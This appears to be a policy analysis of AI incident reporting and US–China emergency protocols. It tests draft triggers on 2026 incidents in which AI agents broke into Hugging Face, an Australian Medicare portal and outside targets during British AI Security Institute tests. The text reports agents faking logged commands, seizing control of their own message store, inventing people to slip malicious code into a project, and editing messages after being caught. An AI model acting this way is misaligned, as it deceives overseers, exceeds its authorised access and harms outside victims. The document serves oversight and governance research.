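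The agents had also faked some of their recorded actions in at least 96 transcripts, so that the log showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out more convincing ones. By 19 July, agents also had administrator control of the system that stored their messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until the next day. An honest company can therefore hand over a log that its own AI has falsified.

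Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the researchers left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on this same OpenAI model. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but are not confident that they would have.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, the researchers could state whether these cuts had removed anything important, and they reported that nothing important was missing apart from the cuts marked in the text. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

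These terms worked because OpenAI had already admitted responsibility and wanted an outside account. But the report appeared 44 days after the last attack on Hugging Face, which is too slow for an emergency. According to The Decoder, METR expects that a full investigation, including the causes of the behaviour, could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A certifier could rule within days on whether an event occurred and explain it later.

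### What developers must report

Several laws now require AI developers or network operators to report serious incidents.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Does a foreign government learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" under the Act. Under the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The EU learns about foreign developers that operate there, and may share reports under confidentiality agreements |
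| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not directly, though the state may inform the US government |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, to a state office | 72 hours | Not directly |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, since November 2025 | Network operators, to Chinese authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | No duty to tell one |

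China's rules have the shortest deadlines, but they cover serious cybersecurity incidents in general, not just those involving AI. None of these rules expressly requires a developer to warn a foreign government whose systems its AI has entered. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have required a report by 15 August, but the report would have gone to New York.

The definitions also leave gaps. Nobody died or was injured in either incident, which rules out most of California's categories. One remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and the agents' faked logs might fit. But that category excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so lawyers could dispute whether it applies. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is too small to matter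 much to a company of OpenAI's size.

These duties also mostly concern the developer's own account of what happened. The EU's AI Office can go further and demand documents and access to models, but a rival state could not count on seeing the results.

OpenAI published its own rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six other incidents. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases have no fixed deadline, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Incidents that affect outsiders go on this "Slow Track", where OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The cases most likely to matter to a rival therefore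 have no fixed deadline. The Medicare incident was not among the six, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days before publishing those reports.

OpenAI is not unusually secretive for an AI developer. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

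### Ways to secure the evidence

Tamper-evident logs would make it much harder to rewrite the record afterwards. The developer calculates a digital fingerprint for each log entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it, so changing entry 500 changes every fingerprint from that point on. Every hour, the developer sends the latest fingerprint to the certifier, who can't use it to read the log. Someone who takes over the log at 3:30 can alter entries made since 3:00 without detection, but not older ones. If OpenAI had done this in July, METR's researchers could have checked whether agents had edited old messages.

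Fingerprints don't reveal an entry that was false when the system wrote it, like the agents' faked commands. A separate machine that the agents can't reach therefore needs to record the activity in the log. Fingerprints also don't stop a developer from destroying the whole log. To guard against that, the developer could deposit an encrypted copy with the certifier and leave the key with a third party, who would release it only under conditions set in the pact.

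Standing access would let outside investigators start sooner. OpenAI agreed to METR's investigation 16 days after the attack ended, whereas investigators already on the premises could have started with the alert on 19 July. But OpenAI's own employees were on the premises in May and June and did not stop the agents, so embedded evaluators would need to receive security alerts directly to do better.

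Employees can sometimes supply missing evidence. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag an incident, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers to state or federal authorities. It doesn't cover reports to a rival government, and an employee who gave company secrets to such a government might face prosecution for espionage. The pact would have to name the certifier as a lawful recipient of employees' reports, and each country in the pact would have to protect those reports in its own law.

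Victims and cloud providers hold records that the developer cannot edit. The agents in the Hugging Face case also used a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud company. In a statement to Reuters, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), Modal's technology chief said that the customer had left the workspace open to anyone and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. That statement clears Modal of blame, so a certifier should ask for the underlying records. Some events will not be noticed by any outside victim. Services Australia learned from OpenAI about the intrusion it had suffered, and a hidden training run may leave no trace on anyone else's computers.

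Outsiders may even depend on developers for the tools to analyse evidence. When Hugging Face tried to study the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests because these contained real attack code, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. METR's researchers had similar trouble until OpenAI switched off the filters for them. A certifier should therefore have a capable model ready on its own machines.

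Finally, a pact could count a refusal of access against the developer that refuses. How strong this evidence is depends on how often innocent developers refuse. Suppose 10 of 100 accused developers are guilty, and 6 of those 10 refuse. If 18 of the 90 innocent developers also refuse, to protect their trade secrets, only a quarter of those refusing are guilty. If safeguards for trade secrets reduce the innocent refusals to about 2, the share rises to three-quarters. Such safeguards therefore make the rule fairer and a refusal stronger evidence of guilt.

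### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reason to guard their logs, since an agent's written reasoning can reveal how the company trained it. OpenAI allowed METR's researchers to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of this reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained the main model. The published report was still informative, so a certifier can publish far less than it reads and still inform the public. It can also read the logs on the developer's premises and take no copies, as METR's researchers largely did.

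If Chinese experts joined an investigation like METR's, Beijing would trust the verdict more, but OpenAI would be less willing to open its logs. One compromise is to let experts from neutral countries read the logs and answer only questions fixed in the pact, such as whether a copy of the model ran on an outside machine. Neither side would be fully satisfied, but both would find it hard to call these experts enemies.

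Companies also object that each extra person with access gives thieves another way in. This is a strong argument against handing over model weights, but many findings don't require them. METR's researchers had no access to the main model's weights but still established what the agents had done. A certifier that needs to run a model can do so on the developer's machines.

Early disclosure can also help attackers if it reveals a flaw before anyone has fixed it, which is a reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the victim. In July, OpenAI told the maker of its compromised server software about a flaw the day after shutting the server down. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's silence left a vulnerable portal online for another month, during which anyone else who found the same way in could have used it.

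Developers also worry about lawsuits. OpenAI's outside lawyers retained the security firm CrowdStrike to help with the investigation, as companies often do to keep findings out of court. A pact could reduce this worry by providing that evidence given to the certifier can't be used in lawsuits against the developer. But victims would still need to be able to sue with evidence from other sources, or a company could escape liability for an attack by reporting it first.

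## Proposals for international AI emergency protocols

OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that one of its models had got into a Medicare portal. Had it been a Chinese government system, Chinese officials might have spent those weeks wondering whether the United States had attacked them. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed in principle to warn each other about AI incidents. This appears to be the only AI emergency arrangement that both have accepted, and they have published almost none of its terms.

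Researchers and campaigners have written fuller plans. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) advises governments and developers on preparing for AI that escapes human oversight. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, 2026) proposes drafting treaties before a crisis so that governments can adopt them soon after one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) matches containment measures to kinds of incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) examines China's existing system. The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit some things in advance.

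| Proposal | Event | Certifier | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | "AI incidents", undefined | Not named | An alert | None published |
| Somani and colleagues | Loss of control, by criteria still to be agreed | Not named | Containment that developers prepare in advance | Not set |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | A crisis, with red lines agreed beforehand | National AI institutes, if governments give them the authority | Ready-made treaties and shutdown tools | Not set |
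| Gruetzemacher | Catastrophic loss of control | Outside the framework's scope | Graded measures for two kinds of incident | Immediate for automatic measures only |
| China's guidelines | Ten categories of incident, four levels of severity | Service providers and Chinese authorities | Measures in four phases | 1 to 4 hours for most reports, under separate cybersecurity rules |
| Global Call | Red lines still to be chosen | Left to governments | Left to governments | End of 2026, for the agreement itself |
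| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Training above a compute limit | A council, at first the United States and China, approves inspections | A ban from the start | No waiting for an emergency |

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the idea of a US-China channel for AI incidents in talks the weekend before President Xi Jinping visited Washington, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Both governments announced the channel on 26 September. In its fact sheet, the US promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI incidents" instead, according to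 The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The difference in wording could matter because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far better than people at nearly everything. A government unwilling to report a break-in by an ordinary agent could argue that no superintelligence was involved. One sentence stating that the two terms mean the same thing would prevent this. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out larger omissions. The White House had given no starting date, and it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share.

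In October Bessent was still proposing the alert procedure, assuming Beijing would agree, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The word "serious" narrows the range of incidents a little, but each government would still decide for itself which ones qualified.

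Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) did not report what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

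Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government accused of breaking the agreement could therefore dispute what it had promised as well as what it had done.

By late November neither government appeared to have published a threshold for the channel or named the officials who would answer it. Their next chance to do so is the December G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

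### What should set off an alert

An intrusion by a country's own AI agents is probably the easiest trigger to agree on. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The government whose agents were responsible would want to be believed, so it would have a reason to call the other.

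Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, mentioned AI-enabled intrusions too, along with a stolen model and a market crash. The last two suit the channel less well. A government that reports a stolen model to its main suspect is making an accusation and revealing a weakness. A market crash needs no alert because everyone can see it, but the evidence of AI's part in it would be in private trading records.

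A call may not convince anyone by itself, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also blame a runaway AI. Suppose the receiving government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. It expects an innocent government to call 90 per cent of the time and an attacker to make a false call 60 per cent of the time. After a call, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate is

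(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22.

The protocol could also require the caller to shut the agents down and hand over agreed records within a day. If an attacker would comply only 10 per cent of the time, and an innocent government still 90 per cent of the time, the chance that a caller who complies is an attacker falls to about 4.5 per cent. The rules for the channel should therefore require a response, even a small one, as well as define an incident.

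Alerts might also come mostly from one side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October outside investigators reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent and seeking information from a map app. Tencent replied that it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination, and that the activity came from evaluations of third-party models.

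If each government reported only on its own companies, a case like Tencent's might never reach the channel. The affected side should therefore be able to send a query that the other must answer by a deadline, as WHO can when it hears about an outbreak from someone other than the government concerned.

Officials on both sides also need practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. A regular test with an invented incident would show whether officials understood the same words in the same way. American stock exchanges learned from a rehearsal that their plans for reopening differed.

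### Plans for a loss of control

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory. These steps are sensible, but they do not specify the trigger itself.

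An indisputable trigger for loss of control is difficult to specify, partly because experts define the term differently. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment and reaches outside servers, and its developer shuts it down the next day. This would probably count as loss of control under a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), because the agent operated beyond the scope its designers intended. It would not count under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Somani and colleagues require "potentially catastrophic consequences", so their definition depends on what might have happened. A government accused of losing control would prefer the safety report's definition, while its accuser would prefer the senators' definition.

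Stix and colleagues of Apollo Research propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction, so no one could certify it. A deviation causes less economic damage than the level at which US agencies treat an event as national. Economic damage is easier to measure than loss of control, but it can only be measured after it happens, and other countries would need their own threshold. Stix and colleagues don't claim that their boundaries are exact.

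Gruetzemacher considers what to do once people have already lost control of AI. He distinguishes accidental incidents, which arise from how systems are connected or used, as when many AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial ones, in which an AI intentionally works against human control. An accident stops once people break the connections between systems, so he recommends automatic shutdowns that reset quickly, like a stock exchange's circuit breakers. A hostile AI would adapt, so governments would have to escalate deliberately and keep it contained until they had eliminated the threat.

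| Severity class | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns and splitting of national networks | Cutting off networks and computing, with international coordination |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

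Gruetzemacher explicitly leaves out detection and verification. He argues that the response should work even when both are poor, and that catastrophes may often be easier to detect than smaller incidents. But someone has to choose between the two columns, which means judging what the AI intends. That was hard even with OpenAI's logs, since the investigators who read them disagreed with earlier accounts of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

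Two governments could also agree on the facts and still choose differently. Suppose that keeping networks down for a month does 50 units more harm than reopening them after a day, while reopening them to a hostile AI does 1,000 units of harm. Keeping them down is worthwhile if the chance that the AI is hostile is above 5 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 3 per cent would reopen the networks, and one that puts it at 8 per cent would not. A pact could reduce such disputes by fixing the length of the first shutdown in advance.

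The Class 2 measures would be the hardest for governments to accept, because few would confirm a finding that required them to switch off their own power grid. Gruetzemacher doesn't address the geopolitics, though he acknowledges that a cross-border response would require either coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty.

### Treaties kept ready for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think a binding agreement is nearly impossible for now, because the United States wants to shield its industry from regulation and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. They expect a crisis to make agreement possible, as Chernobyl did for nuclear safety and the 2008 crash did for banking. They therefore recommend that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties that already contain red lines, and give their AI institutes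 formal powers to act in a crisis.

In effect, the crisis is the trigger for signing the treaty. No government has to accept a restriction today, which makes the plan more realistic than most. But governments would still have to agree that the crisis had come and that AI had caused it. Wilkinson and colleagues list disagreement over basic facts among the barriers to cooperation. Radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden, so the Soviet government could not deny the accident for long. A financial crash that AI systems had made worse would be much easier to dispute.

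Some proposals would have each government define the conditions under which it can make emergency decisions at home. If the United States and China wrote different conditions, one could declare an emergency when the other did not recognize one. Putting the same definition into both countries' laws would avoid that, although whoever certifies an emergency in each country could still apply it differently.

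### China's four-phase system

China's rules are more detailed, but they apply only within China. As Zhang and colleagues explain, China's Emergency Response Law has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. A national plan from February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September for companies offering generative AI adopt the same phases and sort incidents by category and severity. They cover incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

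Zhang and colleagues note that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. They propose that regulators make developers test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safety measures at set capability thresholds. They compare these requirements to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. The requirements would strengthen the first two phases but do less for an emergency already under way.

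If China and the United States matched China's four-level severity scale to an American one and agreed that the highest level required an alert, Beijing could hardly call the definition a foreign imposition. Chinese authorities would still decide which level an incident had reached, so the United States would need the right to ask why an apparent emergency was rated low.

### Red lines and bans in advance

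By late November 2026, governments had signed several declarations but had not reached the agreement that the Global Call for AI Red Lines wanted by the end of the year. On 21 September, more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Australia, backed a Finnish and Norwegian text that proposed a global regulator under the UN. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). Two days later, Amodei asked the UN Security Council for a system to report AI incidents with significant effects on global security.

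In October, about 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for AI with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of significant security incidents (CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). A register would help a certifier learn from past incidents, but it would not commit anyone to respond to new ones.

The Paris call of 9 November comes closer to an emergency protocol. Its signatories promised "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Developers also agreed to plan ways to interrupt their models, although the French announcement included no timetable or penalties (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)). The signatories listed in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden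 yapay zeka adımı* (2026) include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not the American or Chinese government. The companies' signatures are valuable because the companies hold most of the evidence, but the call is voluntary.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids the need to recognise an emergency by limiting the compute that anyone may use for training. A certifier would only have to show that a training run exceeded the limit, not that the model was dangerous. The limit would also apply before a dangerous model existed. But it would stop harmless projects too, and a permanent restriction gives states a strong reason to hide what they are doing. Each country can also apparently veto inspections, which further weakens the treaty. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

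### The case against fixed triggers

Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. In September, soon after agreeing with Xi to set up an AI safety channel, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November he told CBS News that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position".

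His fear is reasonable if a trigger would halt American companies while Chinese ones continued in secret, but it is a much weaker reason to reject alerts, which slow nobody down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody seemed to have a clear answer, so insisting on getting ahead first could postpone any slowdown indefinitely.

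Beijing is more willing to talk about emergencies but has not offered to slow its own AI development. Xi said in the summer that AI should be "always under human control" and called for early warning and emergency response systems, according to Khaleej Times. China can build such systems without slowing down. Because the United States restricts its access to advanced chips, Beijing could also reasonably suspect that a compute-based trigger was another way to keep it behind.

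A fixed trigger also limits a government's discretion. It may fire over something harmless, or in the middle of another crisis when the response would do unusual damage. But a government with full discretion is free to protect its own companies, and its rival knows this. The parties could limit the problem by committing in advance to only the mild first steps.

The objection that triggers come too late is harder to answer. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher adds that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. No diplomatic procedure can keep up with such incidents, but an undefined trigger would cause further delay because governments would have to argue about the definition during the emergency. For the fastest incidents, automatic shutdowns inside each country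 would have to come first. A government could then use the channel to tell its rival what it had shut down and why.

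## Draft triggers tested on real incidents

No international AI trigger is in force yet, so the closest available test is to apply draft wording to past incidents. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) does this with a framework of eight criteria. An official works through them in order until one determines whether to escalate the incident to other governments, alert them to a danger, or discard it.

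| | Question | What the answer leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help cause the incident? | No: discard |
| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | No: discard |
| 3 | Is it one of three events that need immediate escalation? | Yes: escalate |
| 4 | Is it part of a wider pattern? | Yes: assess the related incidents together |
| 5 | Has harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Yes: escalate |
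| 6 | Does its spread call for international coordination? | Yes: escalate, or alert in milder cases |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm affect other countries? | Yes: escalate |
| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a danger to other systems? | Yes: alert. No: discard |

Only the third criterion can escalate an incident before anyone has shown harm. It covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights when nobody has confirmed containment, and a developer's lack of "confirmed ability" to correct or shut down its system. In all three, time to act is short, severe harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. For example, a developer that detects the theft of its weights may never hear about a death they lead to abroad. WHO's list of four diseases works the same way, since a single case requires a report.

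### Ten incidents and their verdicts

Gomez and Machado applied the questions to ten incidents. They then varied details, such as the number of users affected, to see when the verdict would change.

| Incident | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers linked to China use Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on infrastructure | Escalate | Severe harm in several countries |
| xAI's Grok makes sexual images of real people without their consent | Escalate | Spread across borders |
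| Chatbot use contributes to psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| Russian military intelligence funds an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A linked Russian network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
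| A coding agent publicly attacks a person who rejected its work | Alert | Could be severe on a larger scale |
| Police in India disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly does not report a user who later carries out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

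If investigators had confirmed that AI helped to produce the ricin, that fact alone would have changed the response to the plot from discarding it to escalating it immediately. But the police and OpenAI held any record of what the suspect had asked a chatbot, and neither was likely to share it.

Of the ten incidents, the one involving the coding agent came closest to a loss of control. In February 2026, after a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected its code, the agent researched the volunteer and published a blog post accusing them of bias. Gomez and Machado did not apply immediate escalation, reasoning that the agent had stayed within its normal computing environment and its developer could still intervene. The harm affected one person and rated only 2 to 3 out of 5, so the incident drew an alert based on what similar agents might do in larger numbers.

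A rival could plausibly dispute that verdict. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so it is hard to see how anyone could have confirmed that its developer was able to stop it. A rival that read "confirmed ability" literally would have escalated the incident at once.

Two other verdicts show similar problems. The researchers discarded the military case as out of scope, although the second criterion excludes no field of use. Under the criterion as written, this case would probably have been the most severe of the ten incidents. In the psychological harm case, one part of the study rates the combined harm at level 4, while another rates it below level 4 in every category. The incident escalates either way because it crosses borders, but the same researchers seem to have scored the same facts differently.

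Gomez and Machado tested their own framework on incidents they had chosen, and one of the two Russian cases is part of the other. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some points differently, and they leave trials with governments and developers to future work. So there is no evidence yet that independent raters would agree, let alone American and Chinese ones. A future trial should also allow for chance agreement, because two teams that assigned verdicts at random, in the proportions 5, 2 and 3 out of 10, would still agree on 38 per cent of incidents (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3²).

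### Why existing rules would miss incidents

A trigger needs definitions and the data to apply them. Suppose governments want an alert when chatbots start doing more psychological harm than usual. They first need to agree on what counts as a case, then get continuous figures from developers, before they can set a threshold. OpenAI currently counts users who show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", so their figures can't be added together.

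The study finds four features of existing rules that can make them miss incidents.

*These triggers require confirmed harm.* California's SB 53 counts a theft of model weights only once there has been a death or injury. For a catastrophe, it requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The EU's AI Act counts any death, but it requires most other harm to be "serious" without setting a number.

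*The triggers apply to one incident at a time.* SB 53's catastrophe threshold applies to a single incident, so ten similar incidents that each killed ten people would not meet it. Grok produced about 6,700 sexual images an hour at its peak, but no single image would have looked like an international emergency. The framework groups related incidents if they occur within 30 to 90 days of each other, depending on what they share. But it took months or years to connect the Russian incidents, and by then the grouping period had expired.

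*Their thresholds are legal judgments.* The AI Act also covers breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. A company's on-call engineer has to decide that night whether a breach has occurred, though lawyers could argue about it for months.

*The draft triggers require an event with a beginning.* OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users (roughly 500,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This harm has no start date and constantly crosses borders, so a trigger based on its existence would either fire permanently or be ignored. Gomez and Machado would instead set a normal level and respond to a sudden rise, as banks do with fraud. A rise from 0.07 to 0.1 per cent, for example, would mean about 214,000 more people.

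The EU's rules for technology failures at financial firms use testable thresholds, such as whether a failure affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or reaches two member states. A bank can check all of these within a day because the clients are its own. An AI developer often can't see who its model has harmed, so its triggers have to depend on things it can see, such as missing weights.

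### The British test runs of July 2026

The ten incidents predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents got into several outside systems. Besides the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, there was an incident at AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, which is one of the candidates to certify triggers.

AISI ran hacking challenges 122 times across seven models from 25 to 28 July, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block hacking requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

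In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to win over the project's maintainer, and it edited its earlier messages after someone called it out. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left account credentials that agents in later runs found and used.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It told the public on 4 August (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

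### Three draft triggers on three incidents

The following one-sentence triggers are the author's own illustration, and no government or company has proposed them.

- **Replication:** An AI system starts a copy of itself, with its own weights, on a computer that no person chose and whose owner had not approved the copy.
- **Weight theft:** Someone copies enough of an unreleased model's weights to run it, without the owner's permission.
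- **Unexplained compute:** An organisation finds computing on its own machines that no authorised person confirms having started within 12 hours.

None of the draft triggers mentions what the AI knew or intended, because that is hard to establish. In its technical report, quoted by Willison, AISI is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Anthropic had a similar problem when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 correctly noted that it was on the live internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

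In the table, the date is the earliest on which whoever held the main evidence could have taken it to a certifier.

| Incident | Trigger | Does it fire? | Whose evidence | Date | Dispute left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Replication | No copy known | OpenAI and Hugging Face | 20 July | Agents faked some logs, so they could have hidden a copy |
| Hugging Face | Weight theft | No theft known | Hugging Face | 16 July | The agents may have reached private models |
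| Hugging Face | Unexplained compute | Yes | OpenAI | 6 July | "Our staff started the test" |
| Medicare | Replication | No copy known | OpenAI | 12 August | Only OpenAI has the full logs |
| Medicare | Weight theft | No | OpenAI | 12 August | None that is plausible |
| Medicare | Unexplained compute | Probably not | OpenAI | 12 August | The portal's servers also did work that nobody had approved |
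| AISI | Replication | No | AISI | 28 July | Agents helped later agents to continue |
| AISI | Weight theft | No | AISI | 28 July | Unusual data did leave the building |
| AISI | Unexplained compute | No | AISI | 28 July | "You started the runs, but not the attacks" |

The one clear result comes from 5 July, before the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI found that its agents had taken over one of its internal servers. Nobody had authorised the takeover, so the 12 hours would have run out by 6 July, five days before the agents began attacking Hugging Face. A notice to a certifier might have led someone to stop the tests in time. But OpenAI could have argued that its staff had started the test and everything in it. The sentence therefore needs an addition like the one in the longer replication clause, saying that starting a test does not count as starting what its agents do outside it.

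The compute trigger is also too broad. Anyone who breaks into a company's server and runs a command is using computing that nobody authorised, so the trigger would fire for thousands of ordinary hacks. A minimum of 50 AI chips would exclude these, but it would probably exclude OpenAI's server too. It may be better to keep the trigger broad, apply it only to leading AI developers, and at first require only saved records and a private notice.

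In the AISI case, a certifier would face a dispute over who was responsible. Scientific American points out that the institute had deliberately connected the test environment to the internet, so the agents did not break out of it. Anthropic could blame AISI for removing the filters, and AISI could reply that it never told the agents to deceive anyone. If a pact had made AISI the certifier, AISI would have been ruling on its own mistake. AISI promptly admitted the mistake, which is a good reason to believe its account of the facts, but another body would have to judge who was at fault.

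None of the three triggers clearly covers the Medicare incident, even though a foreign company's AI had reached a government agency's private files. The incident is close to the case that worries people about the channel between Washington and Beijing. A fourth trigger could cover it: *an AI agent gets into another organisation's non-public systems or files without permission*.

This trigger would fire for Hugging Face by 13 July, based on the victim's own records, though nobody could name the developer until 20 July. It would fire for Medicare on 12 August, but only if OpenAI reported itself. It would probably not fire for AISI's runs, since the most serious attempts failed. Rivals could dispute that, because AISI said some of the agents' actions had a limited real-world effect. Counting failed attempts would remove the dispute, but it would also make the trigger fire for a great many harmless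 ones.

The fourth trigger does well here partly because its wording came after the incidents, which is also a weakness of Gomez and Machado's test. A fairer trial would settle the wording first. American and Chinese teams would then apply it separately to new incidents that neither side had picked, and publish every verdict they disagreed on.
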